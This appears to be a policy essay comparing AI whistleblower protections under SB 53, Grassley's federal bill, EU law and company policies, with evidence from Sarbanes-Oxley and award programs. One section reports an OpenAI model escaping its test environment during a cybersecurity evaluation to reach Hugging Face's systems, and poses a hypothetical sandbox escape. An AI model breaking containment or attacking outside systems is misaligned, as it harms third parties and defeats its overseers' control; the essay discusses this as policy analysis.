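Google's score also depends heavily on what it told the institute. Google got full marks for protecting responsible disclosures to the media, while Anthropic got zero and OpenAI got five. If Google's policy does offer this protection, it goes further than SB 53 or Grassley's bill. But the public can't read the policy, and AIWI cites a study of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three.

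Meta's record shows how far a company's behavior can differ from its written policy. Its score for AI-specific protections rose from zero in the 2025 index to eight in 2026, but Meta had not answered the earlier survey, so the rise may partly reflect new information rather than new protections. The institute considered Meta's policy reasonable as written but thought Meta undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In a dispute unrelated to frontier AI, Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook, from promoting her book about the company.

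None of the companies scored points for measuring how well its system works, for example by tracking retaliation or the satisfaction of people who used it. None had an outside body certify its system. Outsiders can read some of the promises but can't check whether the companies keep them.

### The campaign to publish the policies

AIWI, formerly called OAISIS, has tried to change this. Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl lead the organization, which is hosted by a German whistleblower charity. In July 2025, at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill, it launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies. More than 35 people and groups signed, including former employees of AI companies, lawyers and academics.

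The campaign asks companies to publish first their full policies and then evidence of how those policies work, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and any complaints of retaliation. AIWI argues that companies have nothing to lose, because a whistleblowing policy contains procedures, not trade secrets. That seems right, so the companies' main objection to whistleblower laws carries little weight here. One company nevertheless sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Koch would not tell Transformer which company it was, because he was still trying to work with that company.

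When the campaign began, only OpenAI had published a policy. Anthropic published one five months later, and the next month OpenAI issued its longer version, which was the clearest improvement in a company policy. AIWI may have helped, but OpenAI told the organization that it had begun its revision before receiving the recommendations. SB 53, which requires an internal channel, was probably at least as important. It took effect 11 days before the date on OpenAI's new policy, which mentions the act and links to the California Attorney General's whistleblower page.

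### Whether employees trust the channels

There is little good evidence about what AI workers think of these channels. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers, and reports that a large share did not know or understand their company's system. One person in its anonymous survey found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected that using official channels would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal. AIWI does not say how many people it questioned or how it chose them, so these answers do not show how common the problem is.

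A larger survey by AIWI and Coventry University, still open in June 2026, may help. It asks employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about their concerns and what stops them from speaking up. Because the survey is anonymous, the researchers check for impostors by controlling how people reach it and by asking questions that only insiders should be able to answer. People who distrust their employer may be especially willing to respond to a whistleblower organization, and the most frightened may not respond at all.

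AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously raised AI safety concerns through journalists. James Ball, who wrote the Transformer article and has worked with many whistleblowers, says that almost all of them tried an official channel before they approached the media. If the insiders in these 16 cases did the same, their companies had a chance to deal with the concerns first.

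## What should be protected, for whom, and before which audience

People who agree that AI workers need legal protection still disagree about which reports it should cover, who should be able to make them, and who may receive them. For example, neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would protect an American AI employee for taking a safety concern to a journalist, even if she had tried every official channel first, while EU law sometimes would.

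The right-to-warn letter has no legal force, but on most points its signatories asked for wider protection than the three legal texts provide.

| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | SB 53 (California) | EU directive and AI Act | Right-to-warn letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone have broken a law? | No, if there was a failure to respond to a danger | No, for employees who work on critical safety risks; others can report only violations | Yes, or be very likely to | No |
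| How grave must the danger be? | "Substantial and specific"; no minimum for violations of federal law or for lapses that could let someone steal a model | Specific and substantial, from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident; no minimum for violations | No minimum | No minimum |
| Which workers count? | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees of frontier developers | Almost anyone who learns of the breach through work | Current and former employees |
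| Who may receive the report? | Managers and others at the company who can act, government agencies, the Attorney General, Congress | Managers, some colleagues, California's Attorney General, federal authorities | The company, public authorities and, under certain conditions, the press | The board, regulators, an independent organization and the public |

### A warning before an attack

In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current American law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told the government.

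Much would have depended on the employee's evidence. She could hardly have described the escape in advance, because the model used a previously unknown vulnerability. She could only have warned that the test's safety depended on nobody having missed a flaw, and her employer could have called that speculation.

Suppose instead that in October 2026 a tester at another frontier developer in San Francisco finds an actual gap, a route from the test environment to the internet. The next test is three weeks away. She thinks the model could use the route to attack an outside company, though she can't tell which one. Suppose also that Congress has already passed Grassley's bill.

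**She tells her manager.** Grassley's bill covers reports to a supervisor, but it may not cover what she reports. It protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger, and the company has only just heard about this one. She would have to argue that planning a test in an insecure environment is itself such a failure. The danger must also threaten public safety, public health or national security, and her employer could say that a break-in at one private company threatens none of them. She would avoid both arguments if the same gap could let an outsider steal the model, because the bill protects reports of that kind of lapse whether or not it poses such a danger.

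SB 53 also covers reports to a manager, and someone who tests for this kind of escape is probably a "covered employee". The type of harm fits too, since the statute lists both unsupervised cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer's control. Whether the harm is large enough is less clear. Stolen data and $200 million in losses would fall well short of the $1 billion threshold, but if she expects the model to shut down a hospital network, she might have reasonable cause to fear more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. She doesn't know whom the model will attack, so any estimate she makes is partly a guess.

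She has a stronger case if her company is a large frontier developer and its published safety framework promises isolated tests. She can then report a broken promise as a violation of SB 53, regardless of the number of victims. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this when they write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold.

If she worked in Dublin, she would need reasonable grounds to believe the company was breaching the AI Act. She wouldn't have to estimate the damage, but lawyers dispute whether the act covers a model that escapes during an internal test. A company that had adopted the letter's principles would have promised not to punish her for the warning, even if the danger was small.

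**She tells an agency.** The manager decides to go ahead with the test, and a week later the employee writes to a federal agency. Grassley's bill now protects her much better because she can point to a failure to respond. Her position under SB 53 hardly changes. She may report to a federal authority, but she still needs evidence of either catastrophic harm or a broken promise. If she worked in Dublin, she could write to the EU's AI Office, and she could have done so without first telling her manager. The letter's signatories wanted companies to give employees an anonymous way to reach regulators, so its principles would also cover this step.

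**She tells a newspaper.** With a few days left and no reply from the agency, she calls a reporter. Neither Grassley's bill nor SB 53 protects the call. In Dublin, she would not have waited the three months the authority has to respond, but she might be able to rely on the directive's exception for an imminent danger to the public interest. Under the letter's principles, she could describe the danger in public, and she could reveal confidential details if the company had no adequate reporting process or its process had failed. But if the company broke its promise to follow those principles and fired her, she might have no legal claim.

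The San Francisco tester would keep some protection after the call. If the company fired her the next day, she could still argue that her protected reports to the manager and the agency had contributed to the decision. Under both Grassley's bill and SB 53, the company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her for the leak alone. Many employers could probably prove that, so by making the call she would risk losing a good claim.

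### Dangers that break no law

The main argument for a danger standard is that the gravest AI risks may come from legal conduct. The right-to-warn signatories made this argument in 2024, and LawAI considers the danger clause the most important part of Grassley's bill. Legislators usually write safety rules after a hazard is familiar, while the people who test a new model may learn of the hazard months or years earlier. Few American rules govern how developers isolate tests, so a law that protected only reports of violations would leave a tester relying on her company's promises.

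In *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, Gantt, a Harvard law student who favors Grassley's bill, imagines an employee revealing, before the public knew, that some AI models lead users to form emotional attachments and contribute to psychotic episodes. The example involves no cyberattack or weapon. Gantt thinks the disclosure would probably fall outside SB 53, but that the harm would "certainly" be a substantial and specific danger to public health.

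He is probably right about SB 53, because the episodes would be separate incidents and the harm would not come from a weapon, a crime by an unsupervised model or a loss of control. "Certainly" seems too strong for the federal bill. The first employee to notice might have seen only a few cases, without knowing how common they were. The company could also have added a warning message and claimed that it had responded appropriately.

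A law that protects only reports of violations has advantages. An employee can ask a lawyer whether her company has broken a rule, and elected legislators, rather than individual engineers, decide what a company may not do. Luskin's proposal to protect reports that a company has broken its own safety protocols would keep some of that clarity. It would help the tester if the company's protocols required isolated tests, but not if the company had never written any protocols.

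The difference between danger and illegality also matters to an employee who refuses an order. Suppose the manager tells the tester to run the test anyway, and the company fires her for refusing. Grassley's bill protects people who provide information or assist investigations, so it would not cover her refusal. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose an amendment to protect employees who refuse orders, modeled on the law for federal civil servants. But it would apply only if she reasonably believed that the order would require her to break a law. If she knew the test was dangerous but lawful, she would be protected for reporting the danger but not for refusing to run the test.

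### Whether "danger" is too vague

People who build AI often disagree about what is dangerous, so a standard based on danger can leave employees and employers unsure what it covers. An employee has to decide whether to report before any court has ruled, and her employer has to decide how to treat her afterward.

Supporters of the standard rely on federal case law, and Sayidali and colleagues stress that courts have not required a catastrophe. The former chief of the US Park Police told the *Washington Post* about dangers that included a rise in traffic accidents on a parkway with too few officers. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court accepted the rise in accidents as a substantial and specific danger.

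Courts still have far less of a record to go on when the danger is an AI model breaking out of a test, although the Hugging Face attack has added a little to it. Before July 2026, an employer could have dismissed a tester's fear of such a breakout as science fiction, but the tester can now cite that attack as an example.

The case law gives no help with another phrase in Grassley's bill, "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau and colleagues say the phrase is unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete it. They make three objections:

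- The employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response.
- Employees and their lawyers could face years of uncertainty before courts settled what counts as an appropriate response.
- A company could point to any response, however cosmetic, as a defense.

These critics overstate the burden on the employee. The U.S. Senate's text requires only that she reasonably believe there was a failure to respond, so she would not have to prove in court that the response was inadequate. A cosmetic response would not defeat her claim if a sensible engineer would have recognized it as cosmetic. Still, the uncertainty is real, and the critics themselves want the bill to pass.

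They also see no clear benefit in the phrase. It might give a company a chance to fix a problem before an employee goes to the government, but New York's rule that an employee must usually tell her employer first does this more clearly. The tester would know whether she had spoken to her manager, but would find it much harder to know whether a court would call his answer appropriate.

### Reports to the press

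In the argument over the press, Gitau and colleagues complain that Grassley's bill leaves an employee two choices when officials fail to act. She can stay within official channels, or go public and lose her protection. They also present public warnings as an alternative to heavier regulation, because companies could innovate freely while insiders alerted the public to any risks that appeared. That seems optimistic, since newspapers have no power to stop a test, though publicity did get OpenAI to change its exit agreements.

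Their argument is stronger because the danger may be lawful. An official who fully agreed with the tester's report might then have no power to stop the test. Protecting reports to agencies would protect the tester's job, but it would not reduce the danger to others.

There are serious arguments against protecting disclosures to the press. If the tester told a reporter where the gap was, an attacker might use it before the company closed it. A company may never fully recover from press coverage of a mistaken warning, whereas an agency could check the warning in private. Developers might also share less with their safety staff, as Joshua Achiam of OpenAI feared in 2024.

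Gitau and colleagues try to meet these concerns with conditions. They would exclude classified information and protect a public disclosure in any of three situations:

- The employee has reported "through internal or external channels", and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period.
- She reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
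- She reasonably believes that reporting through internal or external channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

They say official channels would remain the default, but their wording would let an employee go to a newspaper without ever contacting an agency if her manager had ignored her for a reasonable period. On one reading, it would also let her do so if she expected her manager to punish her, as many whistleblowers do. The EU directive is stricter. Outside an emergency, the employee must either have tried an authority or have good reason to distrust it. Congress could copy that rule and still protect the tester under its emergency exception, since the danger was only days away.

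Gitau and colleagues also concede too much when they call letting employees disclose directly to the public "unprecedented in the US." Federal civil servants are already allowed to do so in most cases. Grassley took his danger test from the law that gives them this right, but he left out the right to disclose publicly. There are reasons to treat companies differently, since private developers have trade secrets and the public has a stronger claim to know what its government is doing. But by allowing public disclosure, Congress would be extending an existing American practice to private employees, as it would by adopting the danger standard.

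### Three gaps in the federal proposals

In their August 2026 article, Sayidali and colleagues reviewed Grassley's bill, the similar amendment to the annual defense bill, and a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. They support the proposals but want Congress to close three gaps concerning NDAs, unpaid testers and equity. All three authors are advocates. Raqda Sayidali and Abra Ganz have worked on whistleblower policy at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank, and Karl Koch runs AIWI.

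They object that the bills help only after an employee has spoken, while an NDA can deter her from speaking even if no court would enforce it. They want a rule like the SEC's Rule 21F-17, under which a company can break the law simply by imposing a silencing agreement. Gitau and colleagues offer a draft that would cover any agreement that "could reasonably be understood" to restrict protected reports. How much it would achieve depends on whether the law protects disclosures to the press, which is disputed. If the law protects only reports to officials and managers, a company could still make its staff promise not to talk to journalists, as long as the agreement clearly allowed the protected reports.

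Sayidali and colleagues propose one sentence that would expressly make taking back a whistleblower's equity unlawful retaliation. Equity makes up 44 to 57 percent of the median Anthropic engineer's pay of about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported data cited by Gitau and colleagues.

The proposed sentence would remove some doubt, but it would not have protected Daniel Kokotajlo, the article's main example, because refusing to sign an exit agreement is not a protected report. A ban on imposing such agreements would have fit his case better, because OpenAI's agreement was broad enough to discourage reports to the government.

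The article is least reliable on contractors. It says the defense bill amendment strengthens the federal approach "by extending protection to contractors as well as employees", wrongly suggesting that Grassley's original bill left them out. The U.S. Senate's text of May 2025 expressly covers current and former independent contractors. Gitau and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the August article, had described this correctly in July. The Congressional Record (2026) lists an amendment by Grassley and Coons on June 24, apparently the one the article means. The amendment could still improve on the bill if it covered employees of organizations other than the developer, such as outside testing firms.

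The remaining gap in protection mainly affects people who test AI models from outside the company. Sayidali and colleagues note that outsiders do a large share of the serious testing, and that many of them are not paid by the developer. A company can cut off their access by suspending an account or invoking its terms of service. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking those terms can be a fair reason to lose access, but worry that a company will use the same power against a tester who finds something inconvenient.

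Gitau and colleagues focus on organizations that evaluate models before release, often through an unpaid partnership with the developer. Researchers at these organizations may notice that a developer has reported results selectively, or designed a test to make a model look less capable than it is. Under Grassley's bill, an "employer" is someone who pays the worker. The evaluation organization therefore could not fire a researcher for telling an agency, but the developer could cut off her access. The bill also protects internal reports only within the researcher's own organization, so a warning sent directly to the developer's safety team would be unprotected.

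Grassley faced a similar problem with the whistleblower provision of Sarbanes-Oxley, which he wrote with Senator Patrick Leahy. Gitau and colleagues recount the two senators' protest that the Labor Department read it too narrowly. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the provision to subsidiaries in 2010. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court confirmed that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

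For AI, Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone a company has given access to a non-public system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. That would cover the evaluation organizations and many invited testers. It might also cover a corporate customer with early access to a model, so a developer could have to defend an ordinary commercial decision to end that customer's contract. It would leave out academics who study released models on their own initiative, although the August article mentions them among the people at risk.

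Lawmakers would also have to rethink the remedies for these testers. Grassley's bill offers reinstatement and double back pay, but an unpaid tester has no back pay. She would probably want her access restored, and under the bill she would have to persuade a court that this was an "appropriate remedy".

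## Whether protection from retaliation is enough

A right to sue helps an employee only after her employer has punished her, though it may encourage her to report if she expects to win and thinks the result would make up for what she could lose. Some regulators and advocates doubt that this is enough. Maureen Mahoney, a deputy director of CalPrivacy, California's privacy agency, said in a press release that "anti-retaliation alone does little to motivate whistleblowers to take the first step" (CalPrivacy, 2026). The agency wanted to pay whistleblowers as well as protect them. Other possible additions are secure ways to report and free legal help.

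### How workers fared under Sarbanes-Oxley

Sarbanes-Oxley gives the best evidence of what happens when Congress creates a right to complain of retaliation, because researchers and journalists have counted the results. *Unfulfilled Expectations*, by the law professor Richard Moberly, examines more than 700 early decisions, using files he obtained from OSHA under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the D&O Diary, a blog about corporate liability, the sample included 470 cases that workers filed between August 2002 and July 2005, of which OSHA decided 361, as well as 236 appeals. Workers won 3.6 percent of the initial decisions, or about 13 cases, and 6.5 percent of the appeals.

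Many whistleblowers lost their cases before anyone considered why the employer had punished them. Fulcrum Inquiry (2008) quotes Moberly as writing that officials concentrated on whether the worker had reported the right kind of misconduct to the right person, worked for the right kind of company, and filed within 90 days. The Labor Department's judges found that more than 95 percent of the cases before them failed at least one of these tests as a matter of law.

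Workers also lost almost 90 percent of the cases in which OSHA considered the employer's reasons, according to Compliance Week, although the contributing-factor standard is supposed to favor workers. Moberly concluded that OSHA had applied the standard wrongly. The Center for Public Integrity (2010), a nonprofit news organization, reported that employers' lawyers instead blamed weak complaints. Workers' low win rate fits both explanations, since it doesn't show how many of them deserved to win.

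Later figures were no better. By May 20, 2011, OSHA had found merit in 21 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and dismissed 1,211, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2011). A year earlier, the same outlet had counted 25 successful claims at the Labor Department, so the two totals can't measure quite the same thing. The success rate was around 2 percent in both counts.

These figures probably make the law look weaker than it is now. They leave out settlements, and Congress and the Supreme Court have made claims easier to win since the first cases.

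But the AI measures contain requirements like those that defeated early Sarbanes-Oxley complaints. For example, Grassley's bill has a 90-day deadline, and SB 53 limits which employees may report a danger that breaks no law. An employee could have strong evidence of retaliation and still fail to meet one of these requirements. OSHA's record is weaker evidence of how she would do if she took her case to court.

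### A dismissal at OpenAI

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would allow sexual content. Sam Altman had announced the mode in October 2025. OpenAI fired her in January 2026, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissal the following month.

OpenAI and Beiermeister disagree about why she was dismissed. According to TechSpot's summary of the *Journal*'s report, OpenAI dismissed her after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. In its statement, the company praised her and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister denied discriminating against anyone and called the allegation "absolutely false", as quoted in Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*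 that the dismissal followed a leave of absence.

Sayidali and colleagues write that "almost no one can prove her firing was retaliation". Retaliation is hard to prove, but an employee in her position would first need a law that covered her objections. Sexual content in a chatbot is very unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law might apply if she reasonably believed that the product would break a law protecting children. Under Grassley's bill, she could argue that the product posed a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety and that the company had failed to respond.

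If she met that test, the short time between her objections and her dismissal would help her show that the objections had contributed to it. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A court would want to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, who made the final decision, and whether the company had dismissed other managers over similar accusations. Most of the answers would be in the company's records, so she might have to sue before she could see them.

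The motives may also be mixed. A company could believe an accusation and still investigate it more eagerly because the accused employee had been an obstacle. An employee who had objected to a product could also have committed misconduct for which anyone would have been fired. The contributing-factor standard places much of the burden of this uncertainty on the employer but can't remove the uncertainty, and no public evidence shows which account of the OpenAI dismissal is correct.

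Anonymity would not have helped much either, because a policy executive who argues against a launch does so openly, as part of her job.

### Who exposed corporate fraud

Employees who expect to lose a retaliation case may say nothing, and a count of such cases would miss them. A better test of a whistleblower law is how often employees expose wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, removed those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles per case to work out who had first exposed the fraud.

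In 152 cases, someone other than the company's management or board exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17 percent of these, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent, although looking for fraud is much closer to their job.

That is well below the nearly 40 percent that Sonia Katyal cited for employee tips. The strict definition of a whistleblower probably explains part of the gap. Dyck and his colleagues credited only whoever first brought the scandal to light, so for Enron they chose the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* over Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

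Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. More than a third of all employee whistleblowers concealed their identity. Several of those who did not were quoted as saying, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't."

Sarbanes-Oxley did not visibly increase the number of employees who came forward. Their share of cases fell from 18 percent before the act to 13 percent after it. This is weaker evidence against legal protection than it appears, because the auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent at the same time, so employees could have exposed just as many frauds as before and still accounted for a smaller share. The study also ended only two years after the act passed, and several other reforms took effect in those years.

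Dyck and colleagues suggested why job protection might achieve little even if it worked. A company that keeps a whistleblower can still pass her over for promotion, and her colleagues can shun her. If the fraud bankrupts the company, she has no job to protect. Bankruptcy matters less in AI, since a warning about a dangerous model would rarely bankrupt the developer. The other reasons apply at least as strongly, because there are few frontier developers and an employee who wants to stay in the field may soon need to apply to another.

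### What awards changed

The strongest evidence for awards comes from the same study. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Such awards are much easier to win in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

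The difference could have had other causes. Health care is heavily regulated, and its employees might feel a stronger duty to speak up or might work closer to the executives who commit fraud. The researchers tested these explanations by adding measures of regulation and the number of management layers in each industry, and the difference remained. They also found that health care had a lower proportion of frivolous lawsuits than other industries, which counts against the fear that awards attract baseless accusations.

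The sample included only 27 employee whistleblowers, though, so the health care figure probably rests on fewer than ten people. The awards were also large, averaging $46.7 million for successful whistleblowers under the act, and an award of $50,000 might not have persuaded anyone to come forward.

Awards may also deter misconduct. Chicago Booth describes a study by a researcher named Lee of companies whose shares were held by public pension funds in states with their own award laws. Fraud against these companies' shareholders could cost the state money, so employees who reported it could claim an award. Lee used models to estimate the probability of fraud from warning signs in company accounts and found that it was lower once the laws applied. Auditors' fees fell by about 5 percent, perhaps because auditors saw less risk. Although the models do not detect fraud directly, the result matters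 for AI, where preventing a dangerous release is worth more than punishing it.

The SEC's program is the best-known model for a new award law. By Bullock and Arnold's figures, it had paid $2.2 billion, an average of about $5 million per person, though a few very large awards probably account for much of that average.

### Why awards fit AI poorly

The federal AI bill offers no awards. The National Whistleblower Center, which supports the bill, says Congress typically creates awards when it passes broad standards for an industry, which it has not yet done for AI. Such standards matter because award programs pay whistleblowers from fines or recovered money, and a company pays a fine only if it has broken a rule. If the San Francisco engineer saved lives by reporting a dangerous release that broke no law, there would still be no fine to share with her.

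Now suppose her company was a large frontier developer and had broken a promise in its published safety framework. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million for the violation. The state pays no awards from these penalties, but if it paid the 15 to 33 percent that CalPrivacy wanted for privacy cases, she could receive $150,000 to $330,000. That is less than a typical year's pay for an engineer at Anthropic, and she could lose unvested equity too. By comparison, the median company in the fraud study paid $34 million in fines and settlements.

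Awards could work better in the European Union, although its AI Office doesn't currently pay them, because fines under the AI Act can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For a company with turnover of €10 billion, an award of 15 percent of the largest possible fine would be €45 million.

Legislators could instead use public funds to pay for warnings about dangers that break no law. They would then have to decide how much to pay for a warning about harm that had not happened and might never have happened. A fine at least comes with an official finding that the company did something wrong. Without such a finding, a program might reward employees for alarming reports rather than accurate ones.

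It is also unclear how much money matters to AI employees. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his equity and received no award for speaking out. But he and the other signatories of the right-to-warn letter did speak out, whereas an award would have to persuade employees who otherwise wouldn't. Dyck and his colleagues note a similar limit in their own sample, since researchers can't observe the employees who weighed the costs and stayed silent.

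### California's privacy bill

In 2026, California considered a whistleblower award program that would cover only violations of its consumer privacy law. CalPrivacy's board had voted for the idea on November 7, 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *CalPrivacy Votes to Advance Three Legislative Proposals Impacting CCPA Compliance*. Assemblymember Pilar Schiavo introduced it as AB 2021 on February 17, 2026. CalPrivacy presented the bill as following the advice on whistleblowers in the state's 2025 expert report on frontier AI.

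To qualify for an award, an employee would have had to file a complaint with CalPrivacy through a lawyer, anonymously if she wished. If the complaint led to a fine or settlement, she could have received 15 to 33 percent of the money collected. According to Mondaq, the agency would have set her share based on how important her information was and how much she had helped. CalPrivacy could also have charged the company an extra penalty to cover the lawyer's fees. If her employer retaliated, she could have sued for remedies including reinstatement and double back pay.

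The bill would have helped some AI employees, such as one who discovered that her company had broken the privacy law while collecting personal data to train a model, but not an employee worried about what the model could do.

AB 2021 seems to have died without a vote. The Assembly referred it to two committees on March 2, and as of September, LegiScan's *CA AB2021* (2026) listed no later action. The Assembly's deadline to pass its own bills was May 29, according to *Legislative Update & Authorization of CalPrivacy's Positions on Pending Legislation* (Mahoney, 2026). *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (National Law Review, 2026) does not list AB 2021 among the signed or vetoed bills. Newsom signed CalPrivacy's other sponsored bill, which expanded consumers' right to have their data deleted, so the legislature was not simply hostile to the agency.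 Nobody involved appears to have explained publicly why the whistleblower bill stalled.

### Whether awards weaken internal reporting

The main business objection to AB 2021 was that it would lead employees to report to the government too soon. National Law Review's *The Future of Privacy Enforcement?* (2026) warned that employees would have a reason to report a company that was already working to comply with the law. An employee who noticed a problem could earn more by reporting it than by fixing it, and even the person responsible for compliance might report it.

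Companies raised a similar fear about Dodd-Frank in 2010. In response, the National Whistleblower Center (2010) studied False Claims Act cases filed since January 2007 and told the SEC that awards had "no impact whatsoever" on employees' willingness to report internally. That conclusion is much stronger than the study can support, because everyone studied had a chance of an award, and their behavior could not show what they would have done without one. The center also campaigns for award programs. Still, its finding fits AIWI's later figure that most people who received SEC awards in 2021 had tried internal channels first.

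The objection may carry more weight in AI safety than in fraud. Executives who commit fraud usually know about it, and telling them may only help them hide the evidence. Managers at an AI company may not know that a test environment has a gap, and they can close it faster than any regulator. An award program for AI could pay an employee the same amount whether she went to the agency first or reported internally and then went to the agency within a set period, so giving her managers a chance to act would not reduce her award.

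### Secure channels and legal help

A secure reporting channel, like those of the EU's AI Office and New York's Attorney General, may protect an employee better than a lawsuit, as long as her employer can't work out who she is. It also works when the danger she reports breaks no law and there is no fine from which to pay her a share.

Before using any reporting channel, an employee may need legal advice on whether the law protects her report and which documents she may take. Award programs help pay for that advice, because a lawyer may work for a share of the award. Grassley's bill would make a company pay the legal costs of an employee who won her retaliation case. That provision is less useful to someone who has not yet reported, or whose case a lawyer expects to lose.

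Nonprofit organizations fill part of this gap:

- **Psst.org** offers technology workers an encrypted "digital safe", where they can leave an account of what they have seen without deciding immediately whether to make it public. Its lawyers can connect people who raise similar concerns, so that nobody has to come forward alone.
- **The Signals Network** helps whistleblowers find lawyers and psychological support, and advises them on their safety and on dealing with journalists.
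- **Whistleblower Aid** represents whistleblowers without charging them, as it did Frances Haugen.

Psst.org's approach suits AI companies particularly well because work on a model is divided among many teams. One engineer may know that the company shortened a test, and another may know that the model failed an earlier version of it. Together they might have enough evidence for a reasonable belief in a specific danger, even if neither does alone.

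None of these groups can give an employee her job back or release her from an NDA, and their money is limited. Whistleblower Aid spent $250,000 or more on Haugen's case. At that rate, supporting all 13 signatories of the right-to-warn letter would have cost more than $3 million, though few cases attract as much attention as hers.

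## One national rule or many state laws, and the attempts to pass a federal bill

Congress could protect AI whistleblowers without changing state law. Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, works alongside the whistleblower laws of California and New York. But in 2025 some members of Congress began trying to stop states from regulating AI. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, threatened protections that employees were about to gain. By June 2026 a House draft had combined preemption with federal whistleblower protection, so advocates had to decide whether to accept the first to get the second.

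### The moratorium of 2025

On May 22, 2025, a week after Grassley introduced his bill, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The budget bill offered no federal safety rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium.

If the moratorium had become law, California probably could not have enforced the safety rules in SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. SB 53's ban on retaliation might have survived, since a judge could treat it as employment law, but employees would have had less to report. For example, an engineer in San Francisco could not have relied on SB 53's rule that large frontier developers must follow their published safety frameworks.

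### The whistleblower groups' letter

On December 2, 2025, the National Whistleblower Center, nine other organizations and seven individuals wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress to oppose any preemption of state AI laws. The signatories, listed in Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), included Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and Lawrence Lessig from the right-to-warn campaign, as well as Psst.org and The Signals Network. They argued that whistleblowers would lose three things:

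1. State safety standards, which define what employees can report.
2. Protection for reporting violations of those standards. Many state whistleblower laws cover any violation of law, and courts in 47 states protect employees who report violations of public policy. If Congress struck down the AI laws, employees would keep only "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist".
3. SB 53's protection for people who report catastrophic risks that break no law.

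The first two arguments are sound against a moratorium like the one in the budget bill. They are weaker against a federal law that replaces state standards with national ones, because California's general whistleblower law also covers violations of federal law. The strength of the third argument depends on where the employee works. SB 53 was vulnerable to preemption because it specifically regulates AI developers, but New York's section 740 protects reports of danger in every industry, so preemption of AI laws would probably not affect it.

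One of the letter's examples does not support its case for state law. Adam Raine died by suicide at sixteen in April 2025, and his family is suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The signatories wrote that an employee who noticed warning signs would have had no legal protection for reporting them outside the company, and that state laws are meant to provide it. SB 53 would not have done so, because a risk to one user is far below its threshold for a catastrophic risk. Grassley's bill, which sets no minimum number of victims, might have helped more.

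The signatories supported Grassley's bill but opposed any deal that traded it for preemption. They thought the bill needed "meaningful AI laws" whose violations employees could report. The bill is slightly broader than that, because it also covers a failure to respond to a danger that breaks no law. But they pointed out that without laws to enforce, a report might lead to no action, and the employee would have risked her career for nothing.

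They cited the 99 to 1 vote as evidence of a bipartisan consensus against preemption, but a senator could reject a moratorium that blocked state laws without replacing them and still want national rules.

### The case for a single rule

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican cosponsor of Grassley's bill, wants national rules. In 2026 she published a draft bill that would create "one rulebook for AI". Blackburn (2026) argued in *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* that if Congress had already passed light-touch rules for the internet, including a privacy standard, it would have a foundation for dealing with many emerging AI threats. She argued that national rules would protect people as well as help the United States compete.

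The technology industry puts more weight on cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. When Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, the CCIA asked the governor to veto it because it risked "creating a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

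CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA supplied its own assumptions about both.

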